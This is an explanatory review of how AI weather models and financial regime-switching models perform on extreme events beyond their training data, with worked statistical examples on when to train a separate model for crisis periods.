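Researchers can make certain that a model has not trained on a crisis by deleting every similar event from its data and retraining it from scratch. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with hurricanes and typhoons. The retrained model forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but it greatly underestimated the intensity of the strongest storms. AI models do better on records that are only local. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast record heat more accurately than a leading physics-based one.

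### Equations and examples

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It uses equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture to calculate the state of each cell a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

An AI weather model uses a neural network instead. FourCastNet, the model in the cyclone experiment, takes the values of 20 variables at points a quarter of a degree apart across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. The variables include wind, temperature and pressure. For a five-day forecast, it repeats this step 20 times, using each prediction as the input for the next. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error over decades of such steps. Once trained, these models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

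AI weather models still rely on physics-based models. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They also depend on physics-based modelling for their starting conditions, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

Physics-based models and neural networks differ most when the weather has no precedent. The equations in a physics-based model apply to a storm of any strength, although the model also contains approximations, such as those for clouds, that scientists have tuned to past weather. A neural network learns only from examples, few of which are extreme. Tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*), so training gives them little weight.

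Emergency services need to know several days ahead where a cyclone will go and how strong it will be. Grid operators need to know how far a cold spell will push up demand, as in Texas in 2021, and engineers design flood defences for the worst storms they expect. On 16 April 2024, Dubai's airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). The storm flooded highways, led to more than 1,000 flight cancellations and interrupted power and water supplies (JBA Risk Management, *Dubai floods*). A drainage expansion that began after the storm should be complete by 2033 (The National, 2025).

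### Training without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From training data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This excluded a quarter of the data, including almost all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-category hurricane scale. They prepared four other training sets for comparison and trained five copies of FourCastNet on each of the five sets. They then tested all 25 copies on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

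| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Storms intensified, though not quite enough |
| A random three-quarters, including every strong cyclone | About the same |
| No strong cyclones anywhere | Storms stalled at around 980 hPa, or weakened |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Storms there intensified, but less than with all the data |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Storms there intensified, but less than with all the data |

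Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Almost every forecast from the model trained on all the data reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the model trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. An emergency planner using those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

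Forecasts for the other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was weak, the model trained without strong cyclones did fairly well for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa, and then predicted almost no further intensification. If the pressure was already below 988 hPa when the forecast began, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in the training data.

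Removing a random quarter of the training data did no harm, so the failure did not come from having less data. The relation between inputs and outcome had not changed either, since storms obey the same physics every year. This is unusually clear evidence that missing examples alone can make a model fail. Standard scores did not reveal the failure, because the model trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest ones.

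Training data on strong cyclones in one ocean partly made up for missing data on those in another, much as data from Italy's lockdown helped to forecast French electricity demand. About half of the cyclones that the researchers had removed were in the western Pacific. A model trained without that half still matched the full model on 3 of the 13 western Pacific test storms.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms outside the tropics, while heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two types. Storms in the training data improved forecasts of stronger ones only if both worked in the same way physically.

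The test was harder than forecasting most real record-breaking storms. The model had to predict storms below 970 hPa after training on no tropical examples below 988 hPa, whereas a real record-breaking storm usually follows others that were almost as strong. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, because each copy took a week to train on four processors. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way.

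### A local record in Dubai

A storm can be unprecedented in one place but resemble storms that have happened elsewhere. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines forecasts of the 2024 Dubai storm. In ERA5, a 100 km by 100 km area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted 55 mm, while another AI model, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm.

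GraphCast's training data contained many storms of the same type that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers think GraphCast learned from those storms, a process they call *translocation*. They found that an area stretching from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influenced its rain forecast for Dubai, which makes translocation plausible but does not prove it. Proving it would have required retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which was too expensive. GraphCast did poorly on the wettest storms of this type in 2020–23, those that brought more than 90 mm of rain.

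### Record heat, cold and wind

In August 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published the first global comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather against HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The final version is titled *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026).

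A record was any value more extreme than all values for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave that covers 1,000 cells at four test times can produce 4,000 records.

Over all of 2020, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

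The AI models mostly underestimated record-breaking weather. They predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES had a similar but much milder bias for heat and wind, and its errors for cold hardly grew with the margin.

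Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models have a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in their training data. If the highest temperature in that data is 40 °C and a model never predicts more than that, its forecast will be at least 1 °C too low on a day of 41 °C and at least 3 °C too low on a day of 43 °C.

But errors can grow like this even when forecasts have no ceiling. The three AI models each produce a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that average is 38 °C and the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Days that turn out hotter than 40 °C will average 41.1 °C, so a perfect forecast of the average will be too low by a mean of 3.1 °C on those days. On days hotter than 42 °C, it will be too low by a mean of 4.7 °C. HRES runs a single simulation rather than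 predicting an average, so it doesn't have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a separate comparison limited to cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, HRES still did better. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) instead converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the same statistical method for all. GraphCast then beat HRES on every type of record. The conversion used the same year's outcomes as the test, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, but not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

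In a related test on records from 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently better at longer ones. They attribute the differences in ranking mainly to calibration rather than discrimination, meaning that the AI models often identified the more dangerous days but predicted values that were too mild.

The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, which provides the starting conditions for HRES, are both estimates, and they often disagree about extremes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when the researchers used ERA5 to define the records and measure the errors. HRES had the smallest errors when the researchers measured errors against ECMWF's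 analysis. For wind records, HRES did better with either dataset.

### AI ensembles in 2026

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts for the same day. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%. ECMWF has long run a physics-based ensemble, so researchers can compare the two kinds of ensemble directly.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. The middle column shows how much each forecast reduced the error in the probability of record heat three days ahead, compared with ECMWF's ensemble.

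| Forecast | Reduction in error | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, fixed most of the missed records, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. The AI ensembles predicted records about as often as they occurred.

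These figures use ECMWF's analysis, which the AI models were also trained on. Only 40% of the records in that analysis were also records in ERA5, and the AI ensembles did worse in some comparisons when measured against ERA5. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better check. At those stations, WeatherNext 2 reduced the error by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. But about half of the station records were still hotter than any member of the AI ensembles forecast, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble.

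Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 to test forecasts further beyond the old records. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles had 18% to 34% less error than ECMWF's ensemble for heat at the old record, and 55% to 62% less for heat two standard deviations beyond it. However, only 28 cases were that hot, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's. The evidence that AI ensembles do better is stronger for extreme cold, since all four beat ECMWF's on the cases that occurred. For wind, one was worse than ECMWF's throughout, and two lost their advantage for the most extreme cases at longer lead times.

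AI models have also improved on cyclones, mainly at predicting their paths. In 2025, for about 90% of the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues could score, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. It still underestimated peak winds. A cyclone's path depends mostly on ordinary large-scale winds, so a model has many more examples to learn from than it does for peak winds.

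These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. The newer models trained on strong storms and heatwaves from around the world, so a storm or heatwave that sets a local record may still resemble one in that data. The comparisons therefore do not test whether a model can forecast an event stronger than any similar one in its training data.

### Simulated extremes as training data

Weather forecasters can simulate crises that have not happened, which lenders and hospitals mostly cannot do. Sun and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, as do Zhang and colleagues, who cite the FourCastNet experiment as a sign that this works. But that experiment compared training with and without historical storms, not simulated ones.

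Running a physics-based model until something extreme happens takes too long. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to speed up the search for heatwaves in France and the American Midwest. They ran 400 simulations of the physics-based model in parallel. At regular intervals, the AI model forecast which ones were heading for a heatwave, and the researchers copied those and stopped some of the others. To work out the true probability of each heatwave, they adjusted for the copying. If they split one simulation into four, for example, each copy would count a quarter as much.

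Using an AI model to choose which physics-based simulations to continue gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves so rare that they occur once in tens of thousands of years, with about a hundredth of the usual computation. When the AI model simulated the weather alone, it got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade.

Other researchers adjust gradually instead of copying. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. AI models can also generate whole sequences of weather directly. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) produced a thousand versions of the days before a given disaster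 this way, but warns that some may not be physically realistic.

Lancelin and colleagues propose using their simulated heatwaves as training data but did not retrain a forecasting model on them. They used a simplified climate model and did not test how well its rare heatwaves match real ones. An AI model trained on such simulations could learn their errors along with the extremes.

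## Separate models for separate market regimes

An investor can keep a separate model or portfolio for each market regime and use the one that fits current conditions. This requires enough data on each regime and a way to recognise the regime while it lasts. In a *backtest* (a simulation of a strategy on past data) covering 1990 to 2026, a portfolio that moved money between assets according to the regime did better than one that held them in equal amounts. It is less certain that estimating a separate portfolio for each regime works better than estimating one from all the data.

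### Hidden Markov models

The usual tool for recognising a regime is the *hidden Markov model*, the kind of hidden-state model Poudel used to label crises. It assumes that the market switches between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values for data such as share returns. The chance of moving from one state to another in the next period, called the *transition probability*, depends only on the current state, not on how long it has lasted.

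The model updates its estimate of the current state in two steps:

1. It combines yesterday's probabilities with the transition probabilities to predict today's state.
2. It multiplies each state's predicted probability by how likely today's data would be in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a crisis day follows a calm day 2% of the time and another crisis day 90% of the time. If the probability of crisis was 10% yesterday, the predicted probability for today is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%. Then shares fall by 3%, and a fall of that size is ten times as likely on a crisis day as on a calm one. The probability of crisis rises to (10 × 10.8) ÷ (10 × 10.8 + 89.2) = 55%. A second fall of the same size the next day would raise it to 91%.

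Researchers estimate the typical values and the transition probabilities from past data, without knowing which state the market was in. They start with a rough guess and calculate how likely each past period is to belong to each state. They then re-estimate each state's values, weighting each period by its probability of belonging to that state, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change. A *mixture model* works similarly but has no transition probabilities, so it classifies each period from that period's data alone.

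### Keeping a state's meaning stable

The fitted states have no names, and their meaning can change when the model is refitted to new data. In an example from *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (Allain and Kogelbauer, 2026), a state first groups months when credit spreads widened, meaning that companies had to pay more to borrow. After refitting, it may also include months when commodity prices rose. An investor who had decided to hold government bonds in that state would then hold them in the wrong months.

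To prevent this, the researchers described four regimes in advance. In the *crisis* regime, market stress is rising and shares do badly. In the *fragile* regime, stress is rising but shares still do better than usual. In *expansion*, stress is falling and share returns are good. In *inflation*, commodity prices are rising. The researchers also labelled 14 past months as examples, including October 2008 for crisis and September 1974 for inflation. They added each example to the training data only a year after it occurred.

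The models used 12 monthly indicators, such as share, bond and commodity returns, starting in March 1971. From January 1990, they were refitted every month on earlier data and used to classify the new month. When the example months were left out, 15.9% of crisis months fell in American recessions, compared with 5.6% of expansion months. When the same hidden Markov model was fitted freely and its states were named afterwards, recessions were more common in fragile months (17.1%) than in crisis months (15.1%).

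The crisis regime in this study is broad. It covers 22.5% of months, or about 98 months in 36 years, and the average spell lasts 2.4 months. That makes about 40 spells, more than one a year, so most were a bad month or two rather than an event like the 2008 crash. A broad definition gives a crisis model more data, but that data is less informative about extreme events.

### Moving money between three assets

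In the simplest test, Allain and Kogelbauer chose the holdings by hand, with shares for expansion, commodities for inflation, and US government bonds for crisis and fragile months. At the end of each month, they divided the money among these holdings in proportion to the model's smoothed probabilities for the four regimes.

The *Sharpe ratio* is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, so a higher ratio means more return for the same variability. The *maximum drawdown* is the largest fall in a strategy's value from a peak to a later low.

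| Portfolio, February 1990 – April 2026 | Growth per year | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares only | 11.07% | 50.95% | 0.79 |
| Three assets in equal amounts | 7.01% | 33.15% | 0.91 |
| Three assets, weighted by regime | 9.16% | 17.08% | 1.19 |

The regime portfolio grew faster than the equal-weighted one and had about half the drawdown. But the drawdown is weak evidence because it depends on the single worst episode in 36 years.

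Some of the advantage may also come from the average mix of assets rather than the timing. If the holdings roughly matched the share of months in each regime, the portfolio held about 58% shares, 30% bonds and 12% commodities on average, instead of a third of each. A fairer benchmark would hold the strategy's average mix throughout. Allain and Kogelbauer propose a similar comparison for future work.

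The result also depends on how the regimes are defined. A model whose states were named after fitting had a Sharpe ratio of 0.98. Another version, with the same holdings and type of model, kept each state's averages and spreads within fixed limits. It classified 79% of months as expansion and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, lower than that of equal weighting.

### Blending portfolios or picking one

Putting all the money into the holdings for a single regime gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.81, compared with 1.19 for the blend. Across five sets of holdings and 12 versions of the model, blending had the higher ratio in all 60 comparisons, though these are far from independent because they use the same market history.

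Blending helps because the current regime is often unclear. In the earlier example, the probability of crisis was 55% after the first fall in share prices. An investor who picks the more likely regime moves all the money and has a 45% chance of being wrong, while one who blends moves only 55% of it.

False alarms that trigger a separate crisis model on calm days can cancel out its benefit. Suppose 10% of days are crisis days, a calm model is wrong on 10% of calm days and 30% of crisis days, and a crisis model is wrong on 25% of calm days and 20% of crisis days.

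| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Calm model every day | 12% |
| Switching with perfect recognition | 11% |
| Switching that catches 80% of crisis days, with false alarms on 10% of calm days | 12.55% |

The imperfect switch performs worse than no switch, mainly because calm days are so common that even a low false-alarm rate affects many of them. With these numbers, switching helps only if fewer than about 6% of calm days trigger a false alarm.

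Smoothing the probabilities reduces false alarms but slows the response. Allain and Kogelbauer averaged each month's probabilities with those of earlier months, giving the latest month about half the weight. If the probability of crisis jumped from zero to 100%, the portfolio would move only about half its money in response, and not until the following month, so it would miss a crash that began and ended within a month.

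### Inflation mistaken for crisis

Each example month entered the training data a year late, so its first classification tests whether the model could identify the regime at the time. These first classifications matched the researchers' labels for 7 of the 13 example months since 1990, namely all four crisis months and all three expansion months. The model classified the other six months as crisis, although the researchers had labelled three of them fragile and three inflation.

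The fragile months made no difference to the three-asset portfolio, which holds government bonds in both regimes. They were also odd examples of the regime. One was December 2018, which the researchers describe as a month of heavy share selling, although they define the regime as one in which shares should do better than usual.

The inflation months were March, June and September 2022, when the portfolio should have held mostly commodities. The model classified them as crisis months and shifted money towards government bonds, which the researchers expect to do badly during inflation. In March, inflation was the most probable regime until smoothing changed the result to crisis. In June and September, crisis was already the most probable regime before smoothing.

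The only example of inflation in the training data at the time was September 1974. The model also assigns each month to a single regime, but 2022 combined inflation with market stress. Allain and Kogelbauer suggest tracking the two separately, so that a month could rank high on both.

### Portfolios estimated from 17 crisis months

Allain and Kogelbauer ran a harder test in which the holdings had to be learned from data, including crisis data, instead of picked by hand. They estimated the best portfolio for each regime from past returns on seven assets, among them emerging-market shares, high-yield corporate bonds and the US dollar. They used a mixture model to divide 190 months before 1990 into the four regimes, and only 17 were crisis months.

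An average over 17 months is very uncertain. If an asset's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, the standard error of the average is 5 ÷ √17 = 1.2 percentage points a month, which is larger than most assets' average monthly return. The researchers therefore used *partial pooling*, which pulls each regime's average towards the average for all months. They gave the overall average the same weight as 24 months of data:

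**estimate for a regime = (months in the regime × the regime's average + 24 × the overall average) ÷ (months in the regime + 24)**

| Regime | Months | Weight on the regime's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 17 | 41% |
| Fragile | 18 | 43% |
| Inflation | 28 | 54% |
| Expansion | 127 | 84% |

Suppose shares lost an average of 1% a month over the 17 crisis months but gained 0.8% a month overall. Partial pooling then estimates the crisis return as (17 × −1 + 24 × 0.8) ÷ 41, a gain of about 0.05% a month. This guards against reading too much into 17 months, but the estimate is too optimistic if shares really do lose 1% a month in crises.

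The researchers pooled only the average returns in this test. They estimated how the assets vary and move together from each regime's own months, apart from a tiny adjustment. With seven assets, they had to estimate 28 variances and covariances from 17 months of crisis data. They acknowledge that a single month could noticeably change the estimates for the smaller regimes.

They kept the four portfolios fixed from 1990 on and used the hidden Markov model to blend them. They chose the portfolios under three settings, each placing a different weight on expected growth.

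| Seven-asset portfolio | Growth per year | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 6.01% | 24.49% | 0.93 |
| By regime, low weight on growth | 5.94% | 7.26% | 1.25 |
| By regime, medium weight | 8.10% | 29.40% | 0.87 |
| By regime, high weight | 7.74% | 35.62% | 0.73 |

Only the most cautious setting had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting. Even its portfolio for expansions held 46% government bonds, so much of its protection in crises came from being cautious all the time. The other settings relied more on estimated average returns, which are the least certain inputs.

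The high setting also shows how historical data can mislead. Its expansion portfolio put 79% into emerging-market shares, but the emerging-market index began only in 1988. For most of the estimation period, the researchers used returns on the MSCI World share index instead.

### Separate portfolios against a pooled one

To test whether separate estimates are better than pooled ones, Allain and Kogelbauer compared portfolios for each regime with a single portfolio estimated from every month together. Beating equal weighting does not show that they are, because equal weighting does not use past returns. The researchers re-estimated both the regime portfolios and the single portfolio monthly from the same growing history, and capped each asset at 40%. They again used partial pooling for the regime portfolios, this time for the variances and covariances as well as the averages.

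From February 1995 to April 2026, the regime portfolios had a Sharpe ratio 0.09 higher than the pooled portfolio's, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with a useful gain or with none. If the true gain is 0.09, the interval would exclude zero only with roughly 50 years of returns, rather than the 31 available here.

The regime portfolios in that comparison matched each month's probabilities with the next month's returns. A version that used the same month's returns had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio (1.56 compared with 1.48), about 0.17 above the pooled portfolio's. The researchers give no interval for that 0.17 difference.

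Of these tests, this one comes closest to directly comparing separate and pooled training, but it compares the pooled portfolio with partly pooled ones. It does not show how each regime's portfolio would have performed if estimated from that regime's data alone.

### Volatility forecasts before, during and after the pandemic

Volatility forecasts provide more data than monthly portfolios, because researchers can compare each forecast with what happened within days. Blake, Gandhi and Jakkula (2025), in *Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods*, forecast the daily volatility of American shares from 2014 to 2025. Their baseline was a regression on volatility over the previous day, week and month. They compared it with three methods that fit a separate regression for each regime:

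- **Hidden Markov model:** it estimates the probability of each regime from recent volatility and blends the regressions accordingly.
- **Clustering by distribution:** it divides the past into segments, groups segments with similar data and uses the regression for one group at a time.
- **Clustering by coefficients:** it fits a regression to each segment, groups segments with similar weights and blends the regressions for the groups.

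All the methods trained on a moving window of 441 trading days, about 21 months. The first three columns of results show the average squared error in millionths, and the last shows the average percentage error.

| Method | Before the pandemic | "COVID" period | After | "COVID" period, percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single regression | 3.40 | 35.35 | 8.63 | 30.13% |
| Hidden Markov model | 3.12 | 36.22 | 7.66 | 31.93% |
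| Clustering by distribution | 3.55 | 33.59 | 7.91 | 32.63% |
| Clustering by coefficients | 3.11 | 31.91 | 7.60 | 30.62% |

The hidden Markov model beat the single regression before and after the pandemic but did slightly worse in the period that included it. Blake and colleagues suggest that the model adapts too slowly to abrupt changes. Its training window may also have been too short. The window used in March 2020 went back only to mid-2018 and contained no comparable crash, so splitting the data by regime could not produce a regression suited to a crash.

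Clustering by coefficients had the lowest squared error in all three periods. But squared error depends heavily on a few large misses, and the single regression had the lowest percentage error in the COVID period.

The ranking also changed for forecasts ten days ahead, made by feeding each day's forecast into the next. In the version that forecast the VIX as well, clustering by coefficients, the best regime method for another task, was the worst, with a squared error of 391.1 in the COVID period. The error was 155.0 for the single regression and 77.9 for clustering by distribution.

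The "COVID" period ran from May 2018 to September 2020, so about three-quarters of it came before the pandemic. The regime methods also used extra inputs, such as the VIX, which the baseline seems to have lacked. In a separate test over all 11 years, adding these inputs to a single regression reduced its squared error by about 6%. Clustering by coefficients improved on the baseline by 9% to 12%, so perhaps half of that gain came from the extra inputs rather than from modeling regimes separately.

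Regime switching did worse at predicting returns. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (Brou and Luger, 2026) includes a two-state model, with separate weights for each state, in a comparison of forecasts of monthly American share returns. Competing models beat the two-state model more often than they beat Brou and Luger's preferred method, which models the size and direction of each return separately.

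### Forecasting the share of crisis days

An investor who trains one model for the next few years faces a different problem, because the best mix of training data depends on how common crisis days will be. Poudel tested on ten share indices whether the change in error implied by the crisis-share identity can be predicted. In each of 84 windows, Poudel trained five types of model on eight years of data and used them to predict whether the index would rise or fall each day for the next two years.

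In hindsight, a classifier could separate calm days from crisis days with a score of 0.93, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The high score is less impressive because the classifier used much the same information about returns and volatility that had defined the regimes.

Poudel's penalty for each window is the change in the crisis share multiplied by this separation score. The penalty correlates strongly with the size of the change in error, at 0.73 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.80) when the penalty is calculated from the crisis share that actually occurred. This is partly because both quantities have the change in crisis share as a factor. Poudel calculated the change in error, rather than measuring it directly, by applying the old and new crisis shares to the model's error rates on calm and crisis days. The separation score hardly varies, so the penalty depends mainly on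 the change in crisis share.

Poudel attributes the near-zero correlation from training data alone (0.08, interval −0.10 to 0.27) mainly to the difficulty of predicting when crises arrive, but the forecasting method was also poor. It used the probability that a crisis day follows a calm one as its forecast of the share of crisis days. That makes sense for the next day but not for the next two years. If calm turns into crisis on 1% of days and crisis turns into calm on 4%, the long-run share of crisis days is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%, not 1%.

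Using the long-run crisis share would probably not have helped much either. It is usually close to the crisis share in the training data, so it would predict almost no change. A better forecast would need information from outside the model, such as how much investors have borrowed.

An investor who switches models every day needs only a good estimate of today's regime, not this forecast. Poudel's result is therefore evidence against choosing a training mix years in advance, but it provides little evidence about daily switching.

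### Backtests and hindsight

Backtests tend to make regime models look better than they are because researchers design the models after the crises have happened. Allain and Kogelbauer kept later data out of each monthly fit, but they chose the four regimes and the 14 example months knowing how markets had behaved up to 2026. Someone in 1990 might not have thought of a separate fragile regime. A fairer test would set aside whole episodes before choosing the examples, as Allain and Kogelbauer recommend.

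A backtest can also include data that a model was trained on. In *RegimeFolio*, Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for each of 21 combinations of seven economic sectors and three volatility levels. They report a Sharpe ratio of 1.17 for 2020 to 2024, compared with 0.85 for a version that ignored volatility regimes. But the models were trained on data from 2020 to 2023, so only 2024 was unseen data. This overlap probably favours the version with more models, because it can fit the training years more closely.

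The researchers also chose the volatility thresholds that gave the highest Sharpe ratio, apparently over the same five years. Some of their results also contradict each other. They give the strategy's return in highly volatile periods as 39.0% in one place and 8.9% in another.

### Tuning one model across several regimes

In *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, Le Grice (2026) trained single models on all the available data, which avoids the need to recognise regimes. Le Grice chose the models' settings by how well they worked in 2022, when American shares fell by 19%, and in 2023 and 2024, when shares rose by 26% and 25%. Le Grice argues that a system that detects regimes can choose the wrong model, and that tuning a model for each regime risks fitting past regimes that may not return.

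The models predicted which of about 300 large American companies would have the best and worst returns the next day. For each candidate setting, Le Grice trained a model on the years before each test year and simulated buying the predicted winners and shorting the predicted losers. Settings scored higher if they had a high average return and Sharpe ratio, and much lower if any one year was bad.

Suppose one setting returns 30%, 30% and −15% in the three years, while another returns 10% every year. The first has the higher average, 15%, and gets 0.40 points for it, compared with 0.27 for the second. But it loses 1.5 points for its negative year, so the second setting scores higher on returns.

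Le Grice then tested the chosen models on data from 2025, which had not been used for tuning. A combination of boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network, gained 51.3% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.44, while the share index gained 18.0% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.77. In every quarter, between 23% and 27% of the combination's picks were correct, compared with an expected 10% for random picks.

The profit is less convincing than the accuracy of the picks. All five individual models had been tuned across the same three years, yet four of them earned less than the index in 2025. Adding random noise equal to 5% of each input's standard deviation cut the combination's return from 51.3% to 25.2%, and noise of 20% cut it to 2.7%.

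The backtest left out the cost of borrowing shares to short. It also included only companies that were still in the index at the end of the period, which probably raised the returns. Le Grice selected the combination from about 161 configurations, but used results from before 2025 to do so.

The results show that one pooled model, or a combination of two, can keep its accuracy in a new year. But Le Grice did not tune the same models on a single year for comparison, so it is unclear whether tuning across regimes was the reason. Also, 2025 had a sharp fall in April but no long crisis.

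## How much crisis data a separate model needs

Training a model only on crises excludes calm examples that might mislead it, but leaves few examples to learn from. Whether the model does better as a result depends on how much crises differ from calm periods and how many independent crises are on record. For the simplest model, a single average, a few lines of algebra give the break-even point.

### The splitting rule

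Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average number of emergency admissions on a crisis day. It has records of n₁ crisis days and n₀ calm days. Daily admissions have a standard deviation of σ in both crisis and calm periods, and the true averages differ by δ. The hospital can average the crisis days alone or all the days together.

The separate average is correct in expectation but noisy. The pooled average is less noisy because it uses more days, but the calm days pull it away from the crisis average. They make up n₀ ÷ (n₀ + n₁) of the data, so they shift it by that fraction of δ. The expected squared errors are

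separate: σ² ÷ n₁

pooled: σ² ÷ (n₀ + n₁) + [n₀ ÷ (n₀ + n₁)]² × δ²

and the separate average has the smaller error only if

**δ² > σ² × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)**

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages. Splitting the data therefore helps only if the true difference is larger than the typical error in measuring it.

With 950 calm days and 50 crisis days, √(1/950 + 1/50) is 0.145, so the gap must exceed about 0.15σ. If σ is 20 admissions a day, that is about three a day. More calm data hardly changes the threshold, which would be 0.14σ even with 19,000 calm days.

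### Fifty days or four crises

This calculation treats the 50 crisis days as independent, but days in the same crisis tend to be similar. If one winter's flu is unusually mild, every day of that epidemic will tend to have fewer admissions than a typical crisis day. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the correlated ones. If the 50 days come from four epidemics and the days within each are almost identical, the effective sample size is about four. The threshold is then σ√(1/950 + 1/4) ≈ 0.50σ, or about ten admissions a day.

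Most real data lie in between. If days in the same epidemic have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 days give about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the threshold is 0.30σ.

The number of crises therefore matters more than the number of days. If the days within each epidemic are nearly identical, adding a month of data from each one leaves the threshold at 0.50σ, but adding four more epidemics lowers it to about 0.36σ.

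Poudel reaches a similar conclusion by cutting a series into blocks long enough for neighbouring blocks to be almost independent. Longer regimes require longer blocks. For 1,000 days with four crises averaging 12.5 days each, Poudel's formula gives blocks of 118 days, so the whole series contains only eight blocks. That figure is a cautious bound rather than an estimate, but it explains Poudel's view that the scarcity of regime changes limits learning more than the number of days does.

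A model with more parameters needs more crisis data because it has more unknowns to estimate. For a linear regression with k coefficients and similar inputs in both regimes, the right-hand side of the splitting rule grows by a factor of k, and δ² becomes the average squared gap between the two regimes' true predictions. With ten coefficients and 50 independent crisis days, the typical gap must exceed 0.46σ to justify a separate model. Four independent observations could not determine ten coefficients.

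### Old data after a break

Economists face the same choice when a relation changes permanently and only the latest data come from the new regime. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that adding some older data can give a smaller expected error than training on the new data alone, which is the usual advice. The older data help most when the change was small, there is little new data, or the noise increased with the change.

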